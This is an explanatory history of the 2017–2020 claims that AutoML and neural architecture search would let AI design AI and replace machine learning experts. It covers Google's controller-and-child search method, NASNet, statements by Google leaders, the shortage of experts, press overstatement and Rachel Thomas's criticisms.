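# Claims of 2017–2020 that AI would build AI and replace machine learning experts

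## How AutoML worked and why machine learning experts were scarce in 2017

Automated machine learning, or AutoML, is software that makes some of the choices a person would otherwise make when building a machine learning model. In May 2017, Google used the name for its own experiments in which one neural network proposed designs for others. From then until 2020, Google executives, market analysts and much of the press presented AutoML as AI that builds AI and as a remedy for the shortage of machine learning experts.

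Their statements mix three claims. The design claim is that AI systems would design AI models at least as well as people do. The access claim is that very many people without specialist training would build their own neural networks within a few years. The replacement claim is that employers would need far fewer machine learning experts (anyone paid to build machine learning models), or none. Any one of these can be true while the others are false. For example, a program might find an excellent network design, but a hospital might still have nobody who can decide what the network should predict.

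### What people decide when they build a model

A machine learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of rules a programmer writes. A neural network is a model made of layers. Each layer takes in numbers, multiplies them by adjustable values called weights, combines the results and passes them on. During training, an algorithm runs examples with known answers through the network and adjusts the weights a little each time to reduce its errors.

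Training finds a neural network's weights, but somebody still has to choose its architecture and hyperparameters. The architecture is the set of layers, their types and sizes, and how they connect. Hyperparameters are settings fixed before training starts, such as how far the weights may move at each step. The line between tuning these settings and designing the architecture is blurry. *Auto-WEKA* (Thornton, Hutter and colleagues, 2012), for example, counts the number of neurons in a layer as a hyperparameter.

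All of this is one part of a machine learning project. Suppose a telephone company wants to predict which customers are about to leave. Before training a model, it has to decide what counts as leaving, such as cancelling a contract or making no calls for three months, then find the records and fix errors in them. In *AutoML to Date and Beyond*, Karmaker, Hassan and colleagues (2020) divided this work into steps and assessed how far each had been automated. The table follows their account, with deployment and monitoring added at the end.

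| Step | What the work consists of | How far software had taken over by about 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Framing the problem | Turning a business need into something a model can predict | Hardly at all; long discussions between data scientists and people who know the business |
| Gathering and cleaning data | Joining datasets, handling missing values, plotting | Partly, with many separate tools |
| Labelling and splitting data | Attaching the right answer to each example, setting some examples aside for testing | Mostly manual, with early attempts at automation |
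| Building features | Turning raw records into informative inputs | Partly, through tools from the preceding five years |
| Choosing, training and tuning a model | Trying methods, architectures and hyperparameters, and comparing scores | The centre of AutoML |
| Reporting and recommending | Telling the business what the results mean | Mostly manual |
| Deploying and monitoring | Putting the model to work, watching for failures, retraining it | Partly, through engineering platforms |

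According to Karmaker and colleagues, a data scientist had to define the task and compile the data before an AutoML system could be used, and then had to interpret its output. *A General Recipe for Automated Machine Learning in Practice* (2023) found that most earlier reviews of the field concentrated on model selection and hyperparameter tuning, and that only two included problem framing as part of AutoML.

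The automated step's share of a project is harder to estimate. Fast Forward Labs' *The promise of Automated Machine Learning (AutoML)* (2017) cited an earlier paper on technical debt for the claim that machine learning code makes up only a small fraction of a working system. But lines of code are a poor measure of effort, and a bad choice of model can make a project fail even when its data are sound.

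### Google's search, step by step

Deep learning, the use of networks with many layers, had removed much of the work of building features by hand, since the layers learn useful features from raw data. But Elsken, Metzen and Hutter (2018) observe in *Neural Architecture Search* that this created a new manual job, designing ever more complicated architectures. Architecture design therefore became an attractive target for automation. In neural architecture search, a program tries many candidate architectures and looks for one that scores well on a given task.

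Google's version came from two of its researchers, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le. It starts from the fact that one can write an architecture down as a string of settings: filter height 3, filter width 5, 24 filters, then the same for the next layer. (A filter is a small grid of weights that slides across an image and picks out a pattern.) A program that can write such strings can propose networks. Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, called the network that writes the strings the controller and each network it proposes a child. For image recognition the loop ran like this:

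1. The controller picks the settings of the first layer, one at a time, then those of the second, and so on. Each pick is a draw from a set of probabilities that depend on the picks before it.
2. The system builds the child from the finished string and trains it from nothing, with 50 passes through 45,000 small labelled pictures.
3. It tests the child on 5,000 other pictures, which the child has not trained on.
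4. The test accuracy becomes the reward. Zoph and Le took the best accuracy from the last five passes and cubed it, which widens the gap between good designs: accuracies of 0.90 and 0.95 become rewards of about 0.73 and 0.86.
5. The reward adjusts the controller, and the next round begins.

The fifth step is reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program learns from scores instead of from correct answers. There is no correct architecture to show the controller, only a number saying how well its last attempt did. The rule that Zoph and Le used changes the controller's weights in proportion to

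(R − b) × the gradient of log P(design)

where R is the child's reward, b is a running average of earlier scores, and P(design) is the probability that the controller gave to that design. The gradient is the direction in which to move the controller's weights to make the design more probable. If the child beats the average, R − b is positive and the controller becomes more likely to make the same picks again. If the child falls short, those picks become less likely. Le and Zoph (2017), in *Using Machine Learning to Explore Neural Network Architecture*, the post that introduced the work to a wider public, said that Google repeated the process "thousands of times". In the image experiment the controller went through 12,800 children.

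For example, if every network has exactly six layers, with four options for each layer, there are 4⁶ = 4,096 possible designs. At one hour of training each, a single machine would need about 170 days to try them all. The controller starts by giving every design the same chance, 1 in 4,096. If the average reward so far is 0.80, a child that scores 0.86 makes each of its six picks a little more likely, and one that scores 0.71 makes each of its picks rather less likely. After some hundreds of rounds, the controller might give one option in every layer a probability of 0.7. The design that combines those six options would then come up with a probability of 0.7⁶, or about once in every eight or nine draws. The controller has still not tried most of the 4,096 designs, and it may have settled on one that is good but not the best.

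The real search spaces were far larger. Zoph and Le allowed four filter heights, four widths and four filter counts, which makes 64 combinations per layer. Six such layers allow about 69 billion designs, before counting the optional connections that skip layers.

People drew up those lists of options. They also chose the pictures, the kind of layer, the training recipe for the child networks and the formula for the reward. They set the child networks to start at six layers and gain two more after every 1,600 samples. After the search, Zoph and Le tuned the winning design's learning rate and several other settings in a separate search. For one version, they also added 40 filters to every layer. The controller was a small network with two layers of 35 units.

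A search space is the set of designs a search can choose from. Elsken and colleagues describe a trade-off in defining it. Prior knowledge about good architectures makes the space smaller and the search easier, but it also introduces a human bias that may keep the search from finding building blocks beyond current human knowledge. Google Research's *Using Evolutionary AutoML to Discover Neural Network Architectures* (2018) describes a later search that replaced the controller with a process modelled on evolution, and explains that the researchers "participated in the process" by supplying sophisticated building blocks and good starting conditions. "AI designing AI" fairly describes how designs were chosen within the space, but whether it fairly describes the whole procedure depends on how much of the eventual quality was already in the options.

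### Four meanings of one word

Research on AutoML began before Google used the name. Elsken and colleagues trace evolutionary search for neural network designs back to 1989, and Auto-WEKA, a tool for choosing and tuning standard methods, dates from 2012.

By 2017 "AutoML" could refer to at least four things. The most modest was tuning, in which a person picks the method and a program looks for good hyperparameters. The second was choosing the method as well. Auto-WEKA did this by searching over 39 classification methods in WEKA, a free software package, together with their settings, and Thornton and colleagues hoped it would help non-experts. Both kinds of tool suit tabular data, the rows and columns of a spreadsheet, and neither invents a new kind of model. The third was architecture search, which was what Google meant by the term. The fourth was automating a whole project, from the business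 question to the report, which Karmaker and colleagues treated as the proper goal of the field and considered far off.

Fast Forward Labs, an applied research group, sorted uses of the term "AutoML" by purpose. Some people meant tools that let anyone do data science without training, and others meant tools that make data scientists faster. Google's project fell under "learning to learn", the automatic design of architectures and training algorithms. People who agreed that AutoML was coming could therefore expect quite different things from it. Fast Forward Labs (2018) wrote that by August 2018 the term had become strongly linked to Google's meaning, neural networks that design neural networks.

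Google's own products also relied on transfer learning, which adapts a model already trained on one large dataset to a new task. A network that has learned to sort a million photographs has layers that respond to edges, textures and shapes, which are useful for almost any picture. A furniture shop can keep those layers, replace the last one, and train the result on a few hundred photographs of its own chairs. By contrast, Google's original form of architecture search trained thousands of networks from scratch to find one design. The difference matters for the access claim because the shop's working model may be due largely to the borrowed layers, in which case it is poor evidence that AI can design AI.

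### The shortage of experts

The idea of automating this work emerged when companies were struggling to hire people to do it. *Strengthening the U.S. AI Workforce* (Zwetsloot, Heston and Arnold, 2019) documents the shortage. On the job site Monster, listings for many AI skills rose more than fivefold between 2015 and 2017, and demand for deep learning skills rose by a factor of more than 30. Universities could not meet this demand, and the number of computer science doctoral students in the United States stayed almost flat from 2007 to 2017. Applications to Berkeley's doctoral programme in electrical engineering and computer science rose from 341 in 2008 to more than 2,500 in 2017, while its intake grew from 10 to 38. Companies were also hiring away the academics who would have taught the next cohort.

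Pay rose accordingly, at least at the top. Feldman (2017), in *AI Engineers Commanding Six-Figure Salaries*, quotes an October 2017 New York Times report that AI specialists, including new PhDs, typically earned $300,000 to $500,000 a year or more in salary and stock. The Times got these figures from nine people who worked for large technology companies or had received offers from them, so they describe a narrow part of the market. According to a later Times report, excerpted in Slashdot's *AI Researchers Are Making More Than $1 Million, Even at a Nonprofit*, OpenAI paid its top researcher, Ilya Sutskever, more than $1.9 million in 2016, including a signing bonus. Ordinary practitioners earned much less. The median salary of American respondents to a survey by Kaggle, a data science platform, was $110,000.

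In November 2017, the Times wrote that "by some estimates" only 10,000 people worldwide had the education, experience and talent to build the algorithms behind the new AI. The estimate appeared in an article on Google's AutoML, which CITRIS's *Building A.I. that can build A.I* excerpts. The Times had used a similar figure in October, and HR Dive reported that it came from Element AI, a Montreal company.

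Element AI's estimate was weak, and at first nobody outside the company could tell how it had reached the number. IndustryWeek's *Just How Shallow is the Artificial Intelligence Talent Pool?* (February 2018), a Bloomberg story, reported that Element AI had searched only for people active at academic AI conferences in the previous seven years. That left out everyone who built models for a living and did not publish. Bloomberg also noted that Element AI had an obvious incentive to make talent look rare, because it sold AI services to companies that could not hire their own experts. The company's chief executive, Jean-François Gagné, said the aim was to get governments and universities to train more people.

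Element AI's new count, based on LinkedIn profiles, was about 22,000 researchers with recent doctorates, or at most 90,000 with doctorates from any year. Tencent, the Chinese internet company, had published an estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 researchers and practitioners, and the firm Diffbot put the number of people with machine learning skills at more than 700,000. Zwetsloot and colleagues attributed the differences to measurement problems and the lack of an agreed definition of an "AI expert". The low counts are meant to cover people who can advance the field, while the high ones seem to include people with only basic skills. Zwetsloot and colleagues still regarded the shortage as real, and the hiring figures support their view.

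What AutoML could be expected to fix depends on the definition of an expert. The 10,000 were researchers, some of whom designed new architectures, and architecture search automates part of that job. The telephone company that was losing customers instead needed someone who could frame the question, repair the records and keep the model running. The press seldom drew this distinction. Feldman's article on salaries, published a few months after Google introduced its search, suggested that the technology itself might ultimately solve the shortage.

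## What Google's leaders and other researchers said AutoML would do

People who spoke about AutoML often combined two of the three claims (design, access and replacement) in one sentence, and access is easy to confuse with replacement. If a bakery that never employed a data scientist starts forecasting its own sales, access has grown but no expert has lost a job. Experts may even gain work fixing the bakery's model when it goes wrong. An example of replacement would be a bank needing only five data scientists instead of 30.

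### Facebook and Microsoft in 2016

Facebook made such claims, and used the name AutoML, before Google did. A year before Google's announcement, WIRED's *Building AI Is Hard—So Facebook Is Building AI That Builds AI* (2016) described three tools that Hussein Mehanna and other Facebook engineers had built. The first, Flow, let engineers test models in bulk. Facebook was using it to train and test about 300,000 models a month, and was releasing several new models a week, up from about one every 60 days. The second, AutoML, cleaned data and used the results of those tests to pick algorithms and settings likely to work. The third was Asimo, which Facebook's engineers called an "automated machine learning engineer".

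Facebook said Asimo could sometimes produce improved versions of existing models, which engineers could use immediately. This was a modest claim about AI's ability to design models, and Mehanna limited it further by saying that Asimo "cannot yet invent a new AI algorithm", though he added that it might one day. Jian Sun, a Microsoft researcher, called his company's way of testing large numbers of possible models "human-assisted search".

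WIRED gave two reasons for building such tools. They would let ordinary engineers use the newest methods, and they would give the top researchers, whose number WIRED put at a few hundred worldwide, more time for hard problems. Neither reason implies that a company would need fewer experts.

### Dean's question in January 2017

In January 2017 Jeff Dean, who led the research group Google Brain, spoke at the AI Frontiers conference in Santa Clara. He said that solving a problem currently required expertise, data and computation, and asked, "Can we eliminate the need for a lot of machine-learning expertise?" MIT Technology Review's *AI Software Learns to Make AI Software* (2017) reported the remark. It belongs with the claims that AI would replace machine learning experts, but Dean phrased it as a question, referred to "a lot of" expertise rather than all of it, and gave no date for the change.

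The same article quoted two researchers from outside Google. One, Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal who had explored similar ideas in the 1990s, called the new results exciting. But he said the method needed such extreme computing power that it was not yet practical to think about lightening the load of machine learning experts or partly replacing them. His objection would no longer apply if computing became cheap enough or the search became efficient enough, and he mentioned no other obstacle.

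Otkrist Gupta of the MIT Media Lab expected the cost to come down. He and his colleagues had built a similar system after frustrating hours of designing and testing models by hand. He thought it would mainly benefit data scientists, by making them more productive and "free to explore higher-level ideas". His hope is compatible with Dean's question, since an employer whose data scientists became twice as productive might keep half of them or take on twice as many projects. Neither Dean nor Gupta said which he expected.

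### Pichai's deadline

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, presented AutoML at the company's developer conference on May 17, 2017. In his post for the occasion, *Making AI work for everyone*, he wrote that Google had shown that "it's possible for neural nets to design neural nets". This is a weak form of the design claim, because he did not say that they do it better than people. He then made the access claim, with the only firm deadline that any of Google's leaders set. He hoped that in "three to five years", or between May 2020 and May 2022, AutoML would take an ability that "a few PhDs" had and give it to "hundreds of thousands of developers", who would design new neural nets for their particular needs.

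Pichai wrote "hope", and he wrote "developers", meaning people who already program, so he was not promising neural networks for the general public. The verb "design" is ambiguous. A developer who uploads labelled photographs to a website and gets back a working classifier has a neural network for a particular need, but arguably hasn't designed it. Read strictly, the forecast requires hundreds of thousands of people to obtain new architectures, but a looser reading requires only that they obtain models trained on their own data, a much lower bar that transfer learning could meet without architecture search.

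In October 2017 Pichai said that only a few thousand scientists could design neural networks. His forecast from May therefore implied a roughly hundredfold increase in the number of people designing them.

Pichai presented AutoML as a response to the shortage of experts. He told MIT Technology Review by e-mail that it could "accelerate the whole field" (*Why Google's CEO Is Excited About Automating Artificial Intelligence*, 2017). The magazine pointed out that AutoML also suited Google's business, because Google wanted companies to build their machine learning on its cloud computing service, which was behind those of Amazon and Microsoft.

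Le and Zoph, who had done the experiments, wrote that they wanted to make the design of models "much more accessible". Le told MIT Technology Review that people chose architectures "by intuition", and that the search had found kinds of architecture that researchers had not thought suitable for the tasks. When the magazine asked whether they were on track to put themselves out of a job, Le and Zoph laughed. The article says the technique was still too expensive for wide use, since the experiments had occupied 800 powerful graphics processors for several weeks. It doesn't quote an answer from either researcher, so it is unclear whether they thought they would never be replaced or only that it wouldn't happen while the technique cost so much.

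### Data and a hundred times the computation

Dean's strongest statement came a few months later, at Y Combinator, a firm that invests in start-ups. Y Combinator's *Jeff Dean's Lecture for YC AI* (2017) places the talk in the summer of 2017, and Ochtarcus' *Jeff Dean on building intelligent systems with large scale deep learning* gives a transcript. Dean told the founders in the audience that their companies probably solved machine learning problems with data, a lot of computing, and a human expert who decided which kind of model to try, how fast it should learn and which dataset to use for transfer learning. He wanted to change this:

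data + computation + human expertise → solution

into this:

data + 100 × computation → solution

Dean said that with the second recipe, "you don't need a human machine learning expert". He introduced it as something Google would like to do, and said it would be really good "if we could do that". He said architecture search was only just feasible at the time, and only for small problems. He wanted it so that more organisations could use machine learning. He estimated that 10 million organisations had suitable data but only about a thousand had hired experts to work on it, so most of them had no experts to replace.

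Dean did not explain where the factor of 100 came from. Le later gave a similar figure in Synced's *A Conversation With Quoc Le* (2018), when he described how he had planned the research. He said that a human expert, helped by intuition and training, might need to try about a hundred networks, and that an algorithm might be 10 to 100 times slower. Google had enough computing power for that, so he went ahead, expecting to reach perhaps 80 percent of human performance. The image experiment then used 12,800 child networks, 128 times the number Le assumed for a human.

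If this is where the 100 came from, it is the multiple of computing power needed to replace an expert's intuition with trial and error in one step of the work, choosing and tuning the model. The calculation does not cover deciding what to predict or collecting and labelling the data, because the search did not attempt those steps.

After the talk, someone asked Dean whether such systems would be a tool for people to build better networks, or whether networks would build networks from then on. "Could be both," he said. He added that the system could run 12,000 experiments in a weekend, which people are "not that good at". He also gave an example of people learning from the machine. Google had run a similar search for rules that update a network's weights during training, and many of the rules it found contained the same factor:

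e^(sign of the gradient × sign of the momentum)

The gradient shows which way to move a weight now, and the momentum shows which way it has been moving recently. If the two agree, the product of their signs is 1 and the factor is about 2.7, so the weight takes a larger step. If they disagree, the product is −1 and the factor is about 0.37, so it takes a smaller one. Dean said this made intuitive sense, and that people could use such results to guide further research.

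In November 2017 Dean told journalists in Tokyo that AutoML might bring machine learning to people who could label data but lacked the skill to create a model. *If data is the new oil* (Sharma, 2017) quotes him as saying "This won't be a ten-year thing", which implies some time well before 2027. The same month he told the New York Times that Google wanted the number of organisations solving machine learning problems to grow from thousands to millions, according to ETCentric's *Google Project Aims to Use AI to Develop More AI Algorithms*.

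Joseph Sirosh, a vice president at Microsoft, told the Times that his company's work was "eliminating a lot of the heavy lifting", and said the same had happened in computer science with every new type of technology. His comparison doesn't support the claim that AI would replace machine learning experts, because the number of programmers kept growing long after compilers took over the job of writing machine code.

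### Negrinho's notes to the New York Times

Cade Metz, who wrote the Times article, had also consulted Renato Negrinho, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University who was developing his own architecture search tool. Metz told him that Google saw the technique as a long-term answer to the shortage of AI researchers, and asked whether this made sense. Negrinho replied with notes, which he published in *New York Times chat about architecture search and meta-learning*.

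Negrinho accepted much of the design claim. He thought a program could conceivably learn to explore architectures better than an expert, and that the methods might outperform hand-made designs once they matured. He expected better tools within one or two years. He also explained that the approach attracted Google because a search can try more architectures as it gets more processors, whereas experts "don't scale as nicely with computation".

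But Negrinho did not think that any of this would replace machine learning researchers, partly because of how the field had developed. Early systems often relied on rules that experts wrote. Later, researchers worked out by hand which features of the data mattered, and let the software learn only a few components. With deep learning, the software learned the features too, and researchers chose the sequence of layers. Each time, the software took over some decisions and researchers moved to more abstract ones. He expected architecture search to be another such step.

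Negrinho also argued that somebody has to set up the learning problem by deciding what feedback the system gets and how to use it. An expert always does this, he wrote, and "there is no other way around it". The historical argument is some evidence about what to expect, but it rests on only two earlier transitions, and the next one could go differently. The argument about setting up the problem is strong against the software of 2017, which could not choose its own task. Applied to all future software, it is only an assertion, because Negrinho gave no reason why a program could never learn to set up the problem itself.

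### The product launch and Dean's later talks

When Google turned the research into a product in January 2018, it mostly emphasized wider access to machine learning. In the announcement, *Cloud AutoML*, Fei-Fei Li and Jia Li of Google Cloud wrote that only a handful of businesses had the talent and budget to make full use of machine learning. The new service would let companies with "limited ML expertise" build their own models, starting with image recognition. Users would upload pictures through a drag-and-drop page and could have a simple model in minutes, or one ready for production in as little as a day. They also wrote that experts would become "even more productive", which is close to the opposite of the claim that AI would replace them.

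The launch customers are weak evidence for the access claim, however, because all three organisations quoted in the post already had technical staff. The post quotes a data scientist at the parent company of Urban Outfitters, the chief technology officer of a Disney division, and the technology lead of the Zoological Society of London, whose conservation technology unit had been working closely with Google's engineers. That July, Fei-Fei Li (2018) made a broader claim in *Empowering businesses and developers to do more with AI*, writing that Google wanted to democratise AI "for everyone and every business" and mentioning agriculture, education and health care among the fields that would benefit.

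Dean was still talking about doing without the expert in 2018, when he asked at the ScaledML conference whether Google could get the human "out of the loop" for solving every new problem in machine learning (Hart, 2018, *Transcript of Jeff Dean at ScaledML 2018*). He explained later in the talk that he meant the loop in which a person runs 50 experiments, looks at the results and decides what to try next. Software can feed the results straight into the next round without waiting for anybody.

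He also said the method needs a good measure of what the user cares about, since the search will optimise only that measure. For sorting pictures, the share of correct answers is often good enough. For predicting which hospital patients need attention first, people who know the hospital have to decide how much worse it is to miss a sick patient than to alarm a healthy one. Taking the "human out of the loop" therefore meant replacing the person who ran the experiments, while someone still had to define success.

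Dean's estimates of the gap between supply and need were rough. He put the number of organisations using machine learning experts, or putting models into real products, at about a thousand in the summer of 2017, a few thousand that November, and 10,000 in 2018. He twice estimated that 10 million organisations had suitable data. His point about access holds with any of these numbers, but they are too imprecise to be a baseline for measuring progress.

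Le gave the clearest dated version of the design claim. In November 2018 he predicted to Synced that "in a couple of years" software would generate the best networks, at least in computer vision, and that people would no longer design them by hand. This prediction can be checked because it names a field and sets a deadline of about the end of 2020. In the same interview Le said that people still had to design the search space, because the full range of possibilities was too large to search, and that their prior knowledge went into it. He called this "less than ideal" and wanted to reduce it. The position had not changed much by July 2020, when Real and Liang (2020) wrote in *AutoML-Zero*, another Google project, that AutoML had so far worked by combining "sophisticated hand-designed components".

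By May 2019 Dean's wording had softened. In a talk at Google's developer conference that month, which VoiceTube transcribed, he again showed data, computation and an expert combining to produce a solution. This time he proposed that more computation replace "some of the experimentation" that an experienced person would do. He concluded from Google's results that computers and machine learning researchers should "work together" to develop the best models. Dean may have changed his mind, or he may have expressed the same view more carefully at a bigger event.

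### Rachel Thomas's objections

The most detailed criticism at the time came from Rachel Thomas, a co-founder of fast.ai, which teaches deep learning to programmers. In 2018, after Dean repeated his formula in a keynote to users of TensorFlow, Google's machine learning software, Thomas published a three-part series about AutoML. She doubted that hundreds of thousands of developers needed to design new neural networks, or that computing power could replace expertise.

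Her first objection was that in many projects, choosing an architecture is nowhere near the hardest or most time-consuming part. Karmaker and colleagues' account of the division of labour supports her, since most of the steps in a project come before or after the choice of model. However, Dean and Le worked in a research group where people did spend a great deal of time on architectures and settings, and Negrinho called the number of choices overwhelming even for experts. The objection therefore does little to weaken the design claim, but it is a strong objection to Dean's formula, which removes the expert from the whole problem because one part of it is automated.

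Thomas's second objection was that transfer learning makes it unnecessary to design a new architecture for each dataset. If architectures carry over from one problem to similar ones, a few researchers can search for good designs and publish them, and everybody else can adapt them to their own data. She had seen no evidence that every dataset needs its own architecture, and she pointed out that some of Google's own research reused designs from one dataset on another. For NASNet, for example, the search found a building block on a set of small pictures, and the researchers used that block to build a network for a much larger set.

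Dean's talk at Y Combinator contains some of the best evidence for Thomas's view, although she did not cite it. He advised the start-up founders to reuse ideas from one field in another, and gave three examples from Google. The same basic model structure could find text in street photographs, rooftops suitable for solar panels, and signs of disease in pictures of the eye, as long as each version had its own training data. These projects needed people to draw boxes around text and circles around roofs, and eye doctors to grade the eye images, but they did not need a new architecture. Each eye image needed seven doctors because two ophthalmologists agreed on a grade only 60 percent of the time.

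Google's best reply is that it could combine transfer learning with architecture search, and the launch post for Cloud AutoML says that the image service used both. Le explained to Synced how a shop or laboratory with about 1,000 pictures of flowers could do this. It could take an architecture that a search had found on ImageNet, a collection of about a million labelled photographs, along with the weights from training on ImageNet, and adjust the model on the flowers. Or it could search for an architecture on the flowers, train that design on ImageNet, and then adjust it on the flowers. Thomas had recommended almost exactly the first route. The second is a counterexample to her claim that one cannot use search and transfer learning on the same problem, though it takes a lot of computation.

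Le went further and predicted that within a few years, searching directly on the user's own data, without transfer, would give the best networks. He said that Google's research had already shown this to be better, but gave no figures. His prediction is hard to believe for a user with 1,000 pictures, because a network trained from scratch on so few examples has little chance to learn about edges and textures. Thomas had also noted that architecture search needs a larger training set, and Le conceded that not many people would want to use a hundred processors on a small dataset. Thomas's argument was stronger on this point, at least for the small organisations that the access claim was about.

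Thomas also pointed out that Google had a financial interest, because a company that rents out computers gains if customers believe that computing power is what they lack. She acknowledged that this does not make the claims false. In his talk at Y Combinator, Dean went from the formula to Google's new chips, which customers would be able to rent later that year, and said they would bring more computing power to the automatic design of models. He also offered a thousand of the devices free to researchers who would publish their results. But Google's researchers also worked to make architecture search need less computing power and published their methods, which suggests that selling computing was not the only aim.

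Thomas also thought Dean's advice was inconsistent with his own research. He was a co-author of the paper on Efficient Neural Architecture Search (ENAS), which reduced the computation needed for a search by a factor of about a thousand. ENAS builds one giant network that contains all the candidates as different paths through it, so a new candidate can reuse weights learned by earlier ones instead of being trained from scratch. A month after the paper came out, Dean told an audience that the way forward was to use 100 times as much computation.

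This is a fair criticism of the formula. By Le's estimate, a human expert tries about a hundred networks. The original search trained 12,800, and a thousandth of that computation would train about 13. The comparison is rough because the methods did not search identical spaces, but if it is roughly right, the software no longer needed more computation than the expert did. Le defended the more computationally intensive method as more flexible, since it can also search for training settings or ways of varying the training pictures, while Google had so far got ENAS to work only for architectures. Reducing the computation needed for a search undermines the idea that users must buy enormous amounts of computing power, but it also answers Bengio's objection from 2017, so the argument against Dean's slogan made automatic design more plausible.

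Thomas disagreed with Pichai about whether people would gain the ability to use deep learning from software or from a course, not about whether access should widen. She thought that a year of programming experience and the use of one graphics processor were enough to start, and that companies would do better to train their existing employees, who knew the business, than to look for people with doctorates. She expected Google's free online notebooks, which came with a graphics processor, to do more for access than AutoML. fast.ai taught the same approach, so she too had a stake in the dispute.

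### Whether anyone predicted the end of experts

Nobody at Google, Facebook or Microsoft predicted in these statements that machine learning experts would become obsolete. Pichai and, in Tokyo, Dean gave deadlines for access, and Le gave one for design, but nobody gave a date by which employers would need fewer experts.

Dean came closest to predicting that machine learning experts would lose their jobs. A listener could reasonably take the words "you don't need a human machine learning expert" as such a forecast, and his formula leaves experts out. But each time he raised the idea, he presented it as a question or a wish, and his reason was always that millions of organisations had no such expert. It is fairest to say that he made replacing experts, problem by problem, a research goal, and did not say when or whether Google would reach it.

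Google's conduct also suggests that its leaders did not expect machine learning skills to lose their value soon. At the event in Tokyo, the company said it had trained 18,000 employees in machine learning, up from a thousand with such skills in 2012, and would put the course online for free early the next year. Sharma, who reported this, added the comment that machine learning "seems like a skill that will soon be replaced by AI", but nothing the article quotes from Dean goes that far. In the Times passage that CITRIS excerpts, Metz wrote more cautiously that Google might soon be able to "partly take the humans out" of building AI systems.

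## The experiments behind the claims and how the press reported them

Most news reports about AI that builds AI go back to three experiments at Google. In 2016, Zoph and Le published an automated search for neural network designs. A larger search in 2017 produced an image recognition network called NASNet, and AutoML-Zero, in 2020, was an attempt to evolve whole learning methods from simple arithmetic. The press often overstated the results, but some of the overstatement began in Google's own papers.

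### Zoph and Le's search of 2016

Zoph and Le tried their method on two standard tests. For images they used CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny colour pictures in ten categories, such as aeroplanes and cats. They trained 800 child networks at a time, each on its own graphics processor (GPU). In the simplest version of the search, the winning design had 15 layers and misclassified 5.50 percent of the test pictures. When the controller also had to set how far each filter moved between readings, the search became harder and the error rose to 6.01 percent.

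Zoph and Le then allowed two layers that shrink the picture, at set positions, and had the controller choose 13 blocks of three layers each instead of single layers. The new search found a design with 4.47 percent error, and adding 40 filters to every layer by hand reduced this to 3.65 percent. The best network designed by people, a version of DenseNet, had an error of 3.46 percent. In their abstract, Zoph and Le compare their network with another version of DenseNet, at 3.74 percent, which they considered more similar to their own. Their claim that their design "rivals" the best human one was accurate, but much of the improvement from 5.50 to 3.65 percent depended on changes people made.

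The other test was the Penn Treebank, a small collection of English text on which a model has to predict each next word. The usual score is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average of log p)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. A model that always gave the right word a chance of 1 in 64 would have a perplexity of 64, and lower is better. Here the controller designed a recurrent cell, the small set of calculations that a network repeats at every word to combine the new word with what it has kept from earlier ones. There were about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible cells, and the controller could try 15,000.

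The search's best model had a perplexity of 62.4, which beat the 66.0 of the best earlier model. That comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because the new model had 54 million adjustable weights and the older one had 24 million. With 25 million weights, the new cell scored 64.0, so its lead at nearly equal size was 2.0 points instead of 3.6. Zoph and Le also put the cell into Google's translation software without further tuning, and the translations improved slightly.

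The 2016 searched cell's lead did not last long. *DARTS* (Liu, Simonyan and Yang, 2018) lists two networks with 24 million weights that reached perplexities of 58.8 and 58.3 using the LSTM, a recurrent cell that two researchers had published in 1997, with better training settings. When Liu and colleagues trained a cell from a later Google search (ENAS) with a newer recipe, its perplexity fell from 63.1 to 58.6. That drop of 4.5 points was larger than the 2016 searched cell's whole lead. A lead of two or three points is therefore weak evidence for an architecture unless both networks were trained the same way. Search caught up again when Liu and colleagues' own method found a cell that scored 55.7, about the same as the best human design at the time (56.0).

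MIT Technology Review reported the 2016 results correctly in January 2017. It wrote that the language design had surpassed published results, that the image designs had rivalled the best human ones, and that such software could take over "some work done by AI experts". Other outlets rewrote this article within days. FinTech Futures' *Google’s AI software beats humans at writing AI software*, a summary of another outlet's summary, added that AI researchers "could be putting their own jobs at risk". MIT Technology Review had said only that companies were paying a premium for experts, but Futurism's *Google’s AI is Learning to Make Other AI* (2017) wrote that the days of premium pay "may be numbered". It also compared the researchers to workers who have to train their own replacements.

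ITPro's headline, *AI software learns to self-replicate*, was even less accurate. Nothing in the experiment copied itself. The controller wrote descriptions of networks that classify images or predict words, and none of those networks could design anything. The article did include, at the end, Bengio's caveat that the amount of computing required made it impractical to replace experts.

When Google introduced the name AutoML that May, Templeton wrote in *Google Reveals Automatic Machine Learning*, an Inverse article whose headline continued "A.I. Can Create Itself", that one AI could direct another's development "without the need for input from a human engineer". That was true only during the hours when the search ran, because engineers changed the options between searches and enlarged the winning design afterwards. Templeton also wrote that the project sounded like science fiction but was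 really an attempt to bring machine learning to ordinary people.

### NASNet

The 2016 method was too slow for large photographs. Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues wrote in Google's 2017 announcement of NASNet, *AutoML for large scale image classification and object detection*, that searching directly on ImageNet would have taken many months. They instead used CIFAR-10 to search for a small part of a network, then built a large network from copies of that part.

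*Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (2017), by the same four researchers, calls the repeated part a cell. The network reuses the design of two kinds of cell. One keeps the picture at the same size, and the other halves its height and width. Each cell has five blocks. For each block, the controller makes five choices: two inputs, an operation to apply to each, and a way to combine the results. Fifty choices therefore describe both cells.

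People decided the rest. They fixed the order of the cells in advance and took the 13 permitted operations from those most common in networks other researchers had published. After the search, they chose how many copies of each cell to stack and how many filters to use. They also invented a training technique that randomly switches off paths through the network, more often as training goes on. They trained the large network on ImageNet from scratch, so it used the layout from the search but none of the learned weights.

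The table compares NASNet's scores with those of the best human designs in the paper. Cutout varies the training pictures by blanking out a random square in each. COCO is a collection of photographs in which a system must locate and name objects.

| Test | NASNet | Best human design |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, error without cutout | 2.97% | 2.86% |
| CIFAR-10, error with cutout | 2.40% | 2.56% |
| ImageNet, accuracy of large networks | 82.7% | 82.7% (81.5% among published results) |
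| ImageNet, accuracy of networks small enough for phones | 74.0% | 70.9% |
| COCO, mean average precision | 43.1% | 39.1% |

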